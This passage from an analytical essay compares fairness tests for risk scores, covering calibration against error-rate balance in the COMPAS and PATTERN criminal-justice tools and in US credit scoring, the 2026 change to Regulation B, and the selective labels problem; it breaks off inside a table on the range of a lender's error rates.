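For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, since the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release or detain. It then matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. It checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

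ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years. It did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missed hearings. It treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores above 4 as higher risk, because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The main comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, and the table gives the figures for the two largest groups.

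| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Wrong refusal rate (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Wrong approval rate (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Not rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 37% | 41% |
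| Rearrested, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Among defendants who were rearrested, white people were much more likely than Black people to have a low rating. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, the first disparity grew to about three to one. Of the defendants who were not rearrested, 16% of Black people and 5% of white people had scores in that range.

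COMPAS also had a score for violent crime, which matters more to a judge deciding whether to detain someone. This score was much less reliable. Of 1,986 people with a medium or high score for violence, only 389 were charged with a violent offense within two years. The wrong refusal rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

These tables treat a score as if it were a decision. A judge could release someone with a score of 9 or detain someone with a score of 2, and the study does not show how many people went to jail because of their scores. ProPublica also did not analyze the COMPAS score for the risk of missing court, so it tested only part of what a bail judge has to predict. Detained people have fewer chances to be rearrested, so the records partly reflect the judges' choices. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull address this problem with data on New York judges.

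ProPublica also ran a regression. Among people with the same prior record, age, sex and later rearrest status, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and 77% more likely to get one for violence. Because the regression holds later rearrest fixed, it is closer to a test of balance than of calibration, and even a calibrated score would usually show a gap of this kind.

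### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe disputed the analysis in a reply published in July 2016, arguing that COMPAS met predictive parity. By this measure, a higher-risk rating should be about as likely to be right for a Black defendant as for a white one. Among defendants with that rating in ProPublica's data, police rearrested 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white.

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on these figures, which ProPublica had published, but they divided the same errors by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by all 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by all 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk, which gives 37%. For white defendants, the same two calculations give 23% and 41%, so the rate is higher for Black defendants on ProPublica's measure and for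 white defendants on Northpointe's.

The 45% figure mattered most to a Black defendant who would not have been rearrested, while a judge who saw a higher-risk rating had slightly more reason to believe it if the defendant was Black. Northpointe's defence was weaker for low ratings, because 35% of Black defendants with a low rating were rearrested, compared with 29% of white defendants.

Chouldechova's identity shows where the gap in wrong refusals came from. Black defendants' rate was 1.91 times white defendants' rate, and that ratio is the product of three factors:

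- 1.63 from Black defendants' higher odds of rearrest
- 1.38 from the larger share of rearrested Black defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk
- 0.85 from the slightly greater reliability of a higher-risk rating for Black defendants

The last factor narrowed the gap but was far too small to close it. The largest factor depends on arrest records, so it may partly reflect policing.

Measured by signed error, COMPAS if anything underpredicted Black defendants' risk relative to that of white defendants. ProPublica fitted a survival model to estimate how quickly people in each risk category were rearrested. Its coefficients imply that Black defendants were rearrested at about 1.3 times the rate of white defendants in the low-risk category, and about 1.1 times the rate in the medium and high categories. ProPublica wrote in its summary that the tool often rated Black defendants as riskier than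 they were. That is true of the 805 it wrongly flagged, but not of Black defendants on average when compared with white defendants who had the same rating.

The data set, which researchers still use, overstates the rearrest rate. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists left out people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been rearrested, which raised the overall rate from about 36% to 45%. This had little effect on ProPublica's main finding, which concerns the wrong refusal and wrong approval rates, because each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same result. Predictive values are more sensitive. If the error rates stay as they were and the true rearrest rate is 36%, the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested falls from 61% to about 52%.

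### Errors by sex in the COMPAS data

By Northpointe's standard, COMPAS was less fair between the sexes than between races. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with that rating. If a judge had detained everyone rated high risk, more than half of the women and about 39% of the men would therefore have been detained even though they would not have been rearrested in that time. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

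The regression showed a difference in the same direction for general reoffending, where women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score. For violent crime, women had about half the odds of comparable men of getting such a score. A tool that overpredicts women's risk on one score may therefore not do so on another.

Saleiro and colleagues advise anyone auditing a tool that can hurt people to measure false positives as a share of harmless people, as a share of those flagged, or both. In bail, this sensibly directs attention to people wrongly refused release. It does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because the first share was higher for Black defendants and the second was higher for white defendants. An auditor still has to choose the denominator, and has to repeat the audit for sex even if concerns about race prompted it.

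### PATTERN and time in federal prison

The best recent official figures on signed errors come from PATTERN, a tool used not for bail decisions but to score people who have already been convicted and sentenced. The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess how likely each prisoner is to reoffend, and the bureau uses PATTERN to do this. A high score can keep a person in prison longer.

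Eligible federal prisoners can use time credits to move earlier to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation in programs, or 15 days if they are rated minimum or low risk and their risk has not risen over two assessments. Over 24 of these 30-day periods, or about two years, the difference can reach 120 days. Prisoners rated medium or high risk also have to petition the warden before their credits can be applied, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit for Congress. A minimum or low risk rating is therefore the favourable outcome, and overpredicting a prisoner's risk can delay their move out of prison by months.

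PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, with one score for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. A prisoner needs a minimum or low rating on both to earn the extra credits. Each score is a sum of points. On the general scale for men, medium risk starts at 40 points. Being under 26 adds 35 points, a long criminal history adds 40, and completing programs subtracts points.

The groups differ on these items. About 29% of the white men in the latest published sample were over 50, compared with 12% of the Black men. A third of the white men were in the lowest category for criminal history, compared with an eighth of the Black men. Black men's higher average scores are therefore unsurprising, and that difference alone does not show whether the scores were accurate.

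### What the federal reviews found

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women) who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. It defined general reoffending as any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years, excluding most traffic arrests. It defined violent reoffending as a rearrest for an act of violence.

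The reviewers adapted Cleary's test by fitting logistic regressions instead of straight lines, because the outcome, reoffending, was yes-or-no. They predicted it from race alone, from the PATTERN score alone, from both together, and from both with the effect of the score allowed to vary by race. If race still helps to predict reoffending once the score is known, the same score corresponds to different rates of reoffending in different groups.

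The table shows each group's average difference from white people of the same sex with the same score, in percentage points. A negative number means the group reoffended less often than white people did, so PATTERN overpredicted its risk by comparison. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
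| Black | −6.6* | +4.9* | −7.9* | +1.6* |
| Hispanic | −4.3* | +1.3* | −4.4* | +0.9 |
| Native American | +12.5* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +2.2 |
| Asian | −9.3* | −2.1 | −9.9 | −3.3 |

On the general scales, PATTERN overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, and underpredicted it for Native Americans. On the violence scale for men, it underpredicted risk for Black men, who committed more recorded violent offenses than white men with the same score. The finding for Asian women is less certain than it appears in the National Institute of Justice's summary, because the sample included only 96 Asian women and the difference was just short of statistical significance.

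The gap of 6.6 points can be converted to points on PATTERN's own scale. At any given score, a Black man's odds of reoffending were 0.71 times a white man's. In a related analysis in the review, each extra point on the scale went with 5% or 6% higher odds of reoffending. At that rate, Black men's scores were about six or seven points too high compared with white men's, which is roughly what the scale adds for being one age bracket younger. A Black man with 43 points would be rated medium risk and lose the extra credits, while a white man who was just as likely to reoffend might have 37 points and keep them.

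The gap for Black men did not vary significantly with the score, so this is not a case of crossing regression lines. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) had found the same pattern among 37,874 people released a year earlier. From the earlier group to the later one, the gap widened from 6.9 to 7.9 points for Black women and narrowed from about 6 to 4.3 points for Hispanic men.

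These errors are measured relative to white people, because PATTERN gives points rather than probabilities and the reviewers had no predicted rates to compare with actual rates. If the tool overpredicted everyone's risk by the same amount, the regressions would not detect it. The reviewers also used rearrest as the measure of reoffending. If biased policing inflates Black prisoners' recorded reoffending, PATTERN overpredicts their general risk by more than the table shows. The apparent underprediction of Black men's violence could also be partly an artifact of biased policing. The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions, which might reduce this problem.

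### A federal tool that passed the test

Risk assessments do not always overpredict Black people's risk. In 2016 Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which helps federal probation officers decide how closely to supervise people after release. ProPublica reported that the study covered about 34,000 people. Skeem and Lowenkamp used Cleary's approach to test whether a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for Black and white people. They found that Black people had higher average scores, but concluded that bias in the tool did not explain the difference.

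PATTERN's general scales failed much the same test on a similar federal population. The tools use different items and the studies covered different years, so the comparison cannot show why PATTERN failed. But it does make it harder to argue that any federal risk tool would produce the same errors.

Calibration does not ensure that wrong refusals are equally common in both groups. Black people who stay out of trouble will still tend to have higher scores than white people who do, because the average score for Black people is higher. Under the supervision tool, these people would be monitored more closely than they need to be. A bail court using a tool with the same statistical properties could jail them.

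### When signed errors and error rates disagree

The National Institute of Justice also published error rates for PATTERN, so we can apply both kinds of test to the same people. The next table gives wrong refusal rates, counting a medium or high rating as a refusal.

| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Black | 41% | 47% | 13% | 9% |
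| Hispanic | 23% | 32% | 9% | 5% |
| Native American | 41% | 67% | 11% | 20% |
| Asian | 12% | 20% | 1% | 5% |

The violence scale passes one test for Native American men and fails the other badly. At equal scores, their rate of violent reoffending was only 1.4 percentage points higher than white men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the scale put 691 of the 1,030 Native American men who had no violent rearrest into the higher categories, a wrong refusal rate of 67%, compared with 29% for white men.

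The sample included only 1,421 Native American men, so the signed-error test could have missed a real difference. But the margin of error runs from about zero to 3 points, and any error in that range would mean the tool was slightly lenient towards them, so it cannot explain a 38-point gap in the other direction. The gap arises because Native American men had an average score of 32, well above the 25-point threshold for medium risk, while white men averaged 18. Their recorded rate of violent reoffending was also about twice as high, at 27.5% compared with 13.0%.

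On the general scale, the two tests give opposite results for Native American men. PATTERN underpredicted their risk by 12.5 points relative to white men, which works in their favour, but their wrong refusal rate was more than double that of white men. Asian men had the largest overprediction of general risk among men but the lowest wrong refusal rate, because most of them scored so far below the cut-off that several undeserved points did not change their category.

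Correcting the tool's signed error for Native American men would mean raising their scores, which would put more men who would not reoffend into the higher categories. Correcting it for Asian men would reduce a wrong refusal rate that is already the lowest. For Black men on the general scale, lowering their scores would improve both the signed error and the wrong refusal rate.

PATTERN differs most clearly from COMPAS in its ratings of Black men on that scale. Northpointe could defend COMPAS by saying that a higher-risk rating was at least as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. PATTERN's defenders cannot say the same, because 66% of Black men in the higher categories reoffended, compared with 72% of white men. Black men in federal prison who will not reoffend are also more likely than their white counterparts to get a higher rating.

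The reviewers prioritized signed errors. They cited Skeem and Lowenkamp's study as an example of current practice, and Chouldechova's result to explain why no tool can meet every criterion. Prioritizing signed errors is a reasonable way to check whether a score means the same thing for everyone, but it gives little information about how many people in each group lose credits they would have used safely.

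Even the error rates only approximate that number. Some offenses disqualify a prisoner from earning credits whatever the score, and 57% of the men in the sample were eligible. Nearly 70% of the Native American men had a current conviction for a violent offense, so many of the 691 may have had no credits to lose. A prisoner can also lose the extra credits through either scale, so it is risky to judge PATTERN's effect from one column at a time.

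The government has so far changed the cut-offs but not the scores. In April 2022 the attorney general raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the general scales for both sexes. This let more people earn the extra credits and narrowed most of the racial gaps in who qualified. A higher cut-off leads to fewer wrong refusals but more wrong approvals. It does not change signed errors, as the National Institute of Justice acknowledged, because each person's score stays the same.

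The 2024 review appears to be the latest. The reviewers expected the next one to cover people released from October 2019 to September 2020, including the first to leave prison after the bureau had used PATTERN to award credits. For earlier releases, the reviewers had calculated scores after the fact. The pandemic may have changed both who got out early and whom police arrested, which would make those results hard to compare with the earlier ones. GAO still listed the 2022 version of PATTERN as the current one in January 2026.

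## Credit scoring and lending

Credit scores in the United States overpredict repayment by Black borrowers, who repay less often than white borrowers with the same score. Yet among borrowers who do repay, Black borrowers had lower scores than white borrowers, so a lender with a fixed cut-off will probably refuse a larger share of the Black borrowers who would repay. Critics often assume that scores underpredict repayment by disadvantaged borrowers, which is true for some other groups, including recent immigrants.

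### The Federal Reserve's 2007 report

Credit files do not record race, and federal law generally stops lenders from collecting it except for mortgages, so for a long time nobody could compare credit scores with repayment by race on a national scale. Congress ordered a study in 2003. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) combined the credit records of 301,536 people with demographic records from the Social Security Administration. TransUnion, a credit bureau, supplied the credit records for June 2003 and December 2004, which showed who had fallen seriously behind on payments in between. Federal Reserve staff tested two commercial scores and one they had built.

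In every group, people with higher scores had fewer serious delinquencies. But Black borrowers, single people and residents of low-income or mostly Black neighbourhoods fell behind more often than other borrowers with similar scores. Asian, married and foreign-born borrowers fell behind less often. These differences remained after the staff adjusted for other personal characteristics and estimated income.

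Recent immigrants are the clearest case of underprediction. Someone who moved to the country at 40 may have a credit file only two years long, like that of a 20-year-old, and young people as a group have poor repayment records. The Board suggested that credit bureaus could add rent, other regular bills and credit histories from abroad to credit files.

The staff also checked whether anything in the credit file was a proxy for race. They re-estimated their model using people of a single race, reasoning that an item that predicted default only through its correlation with race would then lose its weight. The scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the formula was not using race indirectly, but it does not show that the formula worked equally well for everyone.

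The report also found that Black borrowers seemed to pay somewhat higher interest rates on car and installment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. A more expensive loan is harder to repay, so lenders' pricing may have caused part of the difference in repayment.

### Scores and repayment for 25 million people

In *Credit Access in the United States* (2026), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more data. They linked credit files to tax returns and census records for over 25 million people, which gave them people's self-reported race. They studied VantageScore 4.0, a FICO competitor that predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. They took people's scores from 2016 and checked who fell that far behind over the next four years.

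The table shows both tests for people born between 1978 and 1985. The first column of figures is for calibration, and the other two are for balance.

| | Delinquent within four years, among people who scored 650 | Average score of people who were not later delinquent | Average score of people who were later delinquent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 61% | 660 | 552 |
| Hispanic | 52% | 699 | 582 |
| White | 47% | 735 | 591 |
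| Asian | 39% | 752 | 617 |

At a score of 650, Black borrowers were about 30% more likely than white borrowers to become delinquent. Relative to white borrowers, then, the score overpredicted repayment by Black borrowers by 14 percentage points and underpredicted repayment by Asian borrowers by 8. (Bakker and colleagues call the result for Black borrowers underprediction, because they are describing delinquency.)

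The balance test shows Black borrowers at a disadvantage. Among borrowers who avoided delinquency, Black borrowers had scores 75 points lower on average than white borrowers. If a lender required a score of 700, the average white borrower in this group would qualify but the average Black borrower would not. Among borrowers who became delinquent, the difference was 39 points.

An imperfect score cannot pass both tests when base rates differ, and in this sample they differ widely. The published averages imply that about 76% of the Black people and 38% of the white people had a serious delinquency over the four years.

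The two tests also require opposite corrections. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the formula could use race, the gap between average Black and white scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130. This would improve calibration, but a lender's cut-off would exclude even more Black applicants who would repay. To reduce wrong refusals of Black applicants, a team would have to raise their scores or lower their threshold, and accept a larger signed error. Reducing wrong refusals of Asian borrowers doesn't conflict with calibration, because raising their scores would also correct the underprediction, but it would widen their lead on the balance test.

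A third comparison in the paper is harder to interpret. Among people with no late payment of 30 days or more between 1997 and 2020, Black people's average score was 16 points lower than white people's. But the white average in this group was only 551, below the 591 for white people who became delinquent. This may be because many people in the group had very little credit history on file.

The scores were also miscalibrated by family background. At a score of 650, 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families later became delinquent, compared with 43% from the richest fifth. The difference by parents' education was about the same. Miscalibration by race was greatest among people in their early twenties, whose credit files contain little history. Averaged over all scores, Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to become delinquent than white 25-year-olds with the same score. The difference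 shrank by age 30 and then stayed roughly constant. Men and women had almost identical average scores.

VantageScore's formula does not seem to be the cause. When Bakker and colleagues made their own predictions from the credit files, they got much the same pattern, so a different formula using the same files would probably have the same problem.

### What counts as failing to repay

Many of these delinquencies were on bills rather than loans. Among Black 30-year-olds, 36% had a recent non-medical debt in collection, usually an unpaid phone, television, gas or electricity bill, and 24% had a medical one. Only 15% were seriously behind on a credit card, 14% on a student loan, 10% on a car loan and almost none on a mortgage. The average utility debt was about $984.

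Bakker and colleagues' 61% is the chance of falling behind on at least one payment, not the chance of defaulting on a new loan. As they acknowledge, a person who misses a phone bill may still pay the mortgage. The distinction matters more to a mortgage lender than to a card issuer, whose borrowers may treat the card like any other bill.

The result also does not show that lenders treat Black applicants well. Lenders can discriminate in the terms they offer or in how loan officers use their discretion, whatever an applicant's score. A low score can also help cause the delinquency it predicts, because borrowers with low scores pay more for credit. Bakker and colleagues leave that effect to later research. They doubt that unequal loan terms explain most of the gap, since it appears early in adulthood and largely on bills with standard terms.

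Income explains only about 15% of the gap in repayment between Black and white young adults in the simplest comparison, and income and wealth together explain at most about a third. Parents' credit scores alone explain roughly as much, and children who spent longer in places where people repay their debts were more likely to repay as adults. These findings suggest that the repayment gap is real and begins before most people borrow much, but they do not imply that people who grew up at a disadvantage are to blame for it.

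### Why a study based on zip codes found no gap

VantageScore Solutions, which developed the score, reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. It had no record of each borrower's race, so it used the racial make-up of their zip code. Delinquency rates at equal scores were nearly identical across racial groups, so the company concluded that the score was unbiased. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result with their own data by replacing people's reported race with the racial make-up of their zip codes. The gap largely disappeared, even though the borrowers and their debts were the same.

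Averaging over neighbourhoods can hide a difference between individuals. Suppose that at a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers become delinquent wherever they live. Borrowers with that score are 70% Black and 30% white in one zip code, and 10% Black and 90% white in another. Their delinquency rates are then 56.8% and 48.4%, so the gap between the zip codes is 8.4 percentage points, while the gap between Black and white borrowers is 14.

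An analyst who knows only the borrowers' zip codes counts each person in the first zip code as 70% Black and each person in the second as 10% Black. The estimated rates are then about 55.8% for Black borrowers and 50.5% for white borrowers, a gap of about 5 points instead of the true 14.

This blurring should shrink the gap without erasing it. For the gap to vanish, the neighbourhoods probably also have to differ in ways that offset the rest of it, for example if people of every race repay better than their scores predict in places with more Black residents. Either way, the study with individual records provides much stronger evidence. This is a problem for lenders because, outside mortgages, they rarely have anything better than an estimate of race, and a score can pass a test based on such estimates but fail one based on actual race data.

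### Scores that contain less information

A score can be right about a group on average and still be poor at telling its members apart. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem using TransUnion files for 50 million people, linked to property and marketing records. They summarized accuracy with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC about 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for low-income applicants. (For applicants who did not get a mortgage, they looked at repayment of other debts.)

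They then tried to find out why. Neither training a separate model for each group nor using more advanced machine learning narrowed the difference much, so a better model did not seem to be the solution. About half of the difference arose because disadvantaged applicants more often had "thin" credit files, with few accounts or a short history, and more often had a past default. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on file, whose future defaults seemed harder to predict if they belonged to a disadvantaged group.

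Thin credit files can lead to wrong refusals, as in the earlier example, where a lender with an 82% cut-off refused everyone with a 70% chance of repaying. Suppose rent records split 100 such applicants into 60 with a 95% chance of repaying and 40 with a 32.5% chance. The lender now approves the 60, so wrong refusals fall from 70 to 13 and wrong approvals rise from 0 to 3.

The original 70% estimate was perfectly calibrated, so no signed-error test would have detected a problem. The direction of the harm also depends on the group's average repayment chance. If it had been 90%, the lender would have approved everyone, and better information would mostly have led to refusals.

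To estimate the effect in the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender who sees a noisy score and some other information. In the model, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by as much as half. Nearly half of the additional approvals of minority applicants would come from correcting refusals that were inefficient for the lender. This implies that the rest would go to people whom a lender with perfect information would refuse, so greater precision would not reduce every kind of mistake.

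The estimate shows how much the noise matters, but not how to remove it. Some defaults follow a job loss or an illness that no credit file could predict. Many files now include a utility bill only after it has gone unpaid, so paying on time doesn't help a person's score. Adding rent and utility records might help people who pay on time, but it could lower the scores of people who sometimes pay late.

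Bakker and colleagues note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no calibration gap by race among mortgage applicants. They suggest that lenders' other checks may select applicants in a way that offsets the gap seen in the whole population. If so, a bank cannot infer the signed error among its own borrowers from a score's signed error in the whole population.

### Whether a better model would help

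Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better formulas. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the same outcome as a conventional credit score, using Experian credit files for a national sample of one million households. They sorted borrowers into the five risk categories that lenders use, from "deep subprime" to "super prime", once by the conventional score and once by the model.

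The two rankings differed for 41% of borrowers, whom Albanesi and Vamossy describe as misclassified by the credit score. That description assumes the model was right, and the default records mostly support that assumption. Among borrowers the score rated subprime, 48% of those the model also rated subprime defaulted, compared with 17% of those it rated near prime.

The score placed about 20% of borrowers too low and about 21% too high, based on calculations from the published tables. These figures are close because both rankings put the same share of people in each category, so roughly one person had to move down for each person who moved up. Being placed too low can have serious consequences. After adjusting for age and location, 17% of subprime applicants got a credit card, compared with 30% of near-prime applicants.

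The model improved accuracy most for the groups for which the credit score was least accurate. The AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for minority borrowers, from 0.86 to 0.91 for other borrowers, and from 0.74 to 0.86 for the poorest fifth of borrowers. Low-income borrowers who went on to repay moved up about 6 percentiles in the ranking, equivalent to about 33 points on the credit score, while minority borrowers who repaid moved up about 2 percentiles.

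The result for minority borrowers is weaker than the others. In the main data, Albanesi and Vamossy counted someone as a minority borrower if more than half the people in their zip code were Black or Hispanic. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers, where they knew each person's race, minority borrowers moved down by about 1 percentile relative to other mortgage borrowers, while young and low-income borrowers still gained.

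Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to selection. Having a mortgage raises a conventional score by adding variety to a person's debts, and their model gives that variety less weight. Their explanation is plausible, but they changed how they measured race as well as the sample. Given what happened to VantageScore's study, the zip codes could also be a cause.

Albanesi and Vamossy's findings conflict with Blattner and Nelson's view that the data, rather than the formula, are the main obstacle. This may be partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Blattner and Nelson tested whether new formulas narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups, while Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial score whose exact inputs and restrictions are secret. Their sample also seems to include people who were already 90 days behind. Credit modellers usually exclude such people,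 and a model that easily identifies them will look very accurate.

It is therefore too early to say that machine learning will reduce wrong refusals for minority applicants. The evidence is stronger for young and low-income borrowers, who gained in both of Albanesi and Vamossy's samples. Both teams agree that existing scores are less accurate for disadvantaged groups, and that credit files with more useful information would help.

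### The cost of equal opportunity in the FICO data

A lender can also keep the same score and change the threshold. Using the FICO data described earlier, from the Federal Reserve's 2007 study, Hardt and colleagues compared five rules for lending to Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants, with the same break-even point of 82%.

| Rule | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| The most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
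| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule sets each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group do not default. Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at a given score, so this rule would require a higher score from them. Equal opportunity requires a lower threshold for Black applicants than for white applicants. A bank that corrected the signed error would therefore move away from refusing creditworthy applicants at equal rates across groups.

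Ignoring race costs the lender only 0.7% of the maximum profit, so the signed errors had little effect on profit in these data. Moving from a single threshold to equal opportunity costs another 6.5 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost, because a lender that predicts badly for one group loses money under equal opportunity and so has a reason to collect better information about that group. With a single threshold, the burden of poor predictions falls more on applicants who would have repaid but are refused loans.

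The figures are based on the broad definition of default mentioned earlier and on the assumption that every loan earns or loses a fixed amount, so they are not forecasts of a bank's profit.

### Separate thresholds for lower-income areas

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested a similar idea with neighbourhoods instead of race in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*. They used credit records from 2000 to 2021 to train two models to predict default within two years. One was a logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, and the other was XGBoost, a machine-learning model. They defined a lower-income area as a census tract with a median income below 80% of the surrounding region's median. They excluded anyone already seriously behind on a debt.

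A hypothetical lender loses four units on each default and earns one on each repaid loan, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Using an XGBoost model and the most profitable single threshold, it approved 85% of applicants who would repay in lower-income areas and 91% in other areas, so it wrongly refused 15% and 9% respectively. The lender could close this gap by lowering the threshold only for lower-income areas, so nobody in other areas would lose a loan.

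Under the policy, the share of people in lower-income areas who got a loan and later defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. Meursault and colleagues count these people as harmed by it, since a default damages their finances and their chances of borrowing again. Simulated profit fell by about 0.6%.

The paper probably overstates how many more repayers the policy approved. It reports 9.6 more approved repayers and 1.8 more approved defaulters for every 100 people in lower-income areas. With each default costing the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the additional defaulters would cost 7.2 units and the additional repayers would earn 9.6. Profit would therefore rise, but the paper reports that it fell. If the profit figure is right, there were fewer than 7.2 additional repayers per 100 people, or fewer than four for each additional defaulter. The policy may still be worthwhile, depending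 on how much a refusal and a default each hurt the borrower.

A lender could also close only part of the gap. Meursault and colleagues tried thresholds one-third and two-thirds of the way to equality, which cost less than full equality. They also point out that a lender switching from logistic regression to XGBoost could equalize approval rates for repayers and still earn more than before. On a scale where the best possible profit is 1,000, its profit would rise from just under 990 to just under 995. Equality would still reduce its profit, because it could earn 1,000 by switching to XGBoost and keeping one threshold.

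The cost is about a tenth of that in the FICO data. The choice of groups probably explains much of the difference, though the studies also differ in their models, years and samples. Lower-income areas contain many people with good credit, and the gap in approval rates among repayers was only 6 points to begin with. Thresholds based on neighbourhood would help only those Black applicants who live in these areas.

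### What US law allows

A lender in the United States could not legally adopt the FICO study's race-specific thresholds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 and extended to race in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age in any part of a credit transaction. Setting thresholds by race is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Meursault and colleagues were unsure whether even their neighbourhood thresholds would be legal, because where people live is correlated with race.

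Until recently, Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also covered disparate impact, under what it called the "effects test". A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms a protected group disproportionately, without a legitimate justification. For example, someone might challenge a minimum credit score on this basis.

A rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B on July 21, 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims because it lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. The Federal Reserve Board had relied on reports by congressional committees when it added the effects test in 1977. In one of these reports, a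 Senate committee stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims, so courts could still reject the CFPB's reading. The agency had changed its practice before the rule took effect. It told Congress that spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

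Evidence on credit scores would have helped both sides in an effects-test case. A lender could cite Bakker and colleagues to show that its score did not underpredict repayment by Black borrowers. A plaintiff could cite Blattner and Nelson to argue that the score poorly predicted which minority applicants would repay, and that better records would let the lender approve more of them.

Other laws still allow some of these claims. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage applicant can still challenge a neutral rule under federal law. Someone refused a credit card or a car loan can no longer rely on Regulation B for such a challenge. Intentional discrimination remains illegal for every kind of credit. The CFPB's rule also does not change state laws. In July 2025, for example, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million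 settlement with the student lender Earnest over its automated underwriting, relying on state consumer protection law as well as the federal Act.

The rule also narrows an exception that might have allowed separate thresholds. Lenders can set up "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and Meursault and colleagues suggested trying their thresholds in one. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The agency has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on designing these programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The rule does not ban neighbourhood income as a criterion, but a lender that tried it would have less official guidance.

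Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in the District of Columbia on May 27, 2026, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reported. They did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). As of that date, no reported ruling had blocked the rule, and the effects test remained out of Regulation B.

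## Measuring errors when refused people's outcomes are never seen

A bank cannot calculate its wrong refusal rate from its own records, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with defendants they detain. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which people have a recorded outcome, or label.

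### What a lender's records can show

The lender in the worked example would know only the first four rows of this table. The last two rows give the range of values that fit the lender's records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 480 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 20 |
| Refused, result unknown | 220 | 500 |
| Defaulters among the approved | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Wrong refusal rate | 0% to 23.4% | 0% to 51.0% |
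| Wrong approval rate | 21.4% to 100% | 3.8% to 100% |

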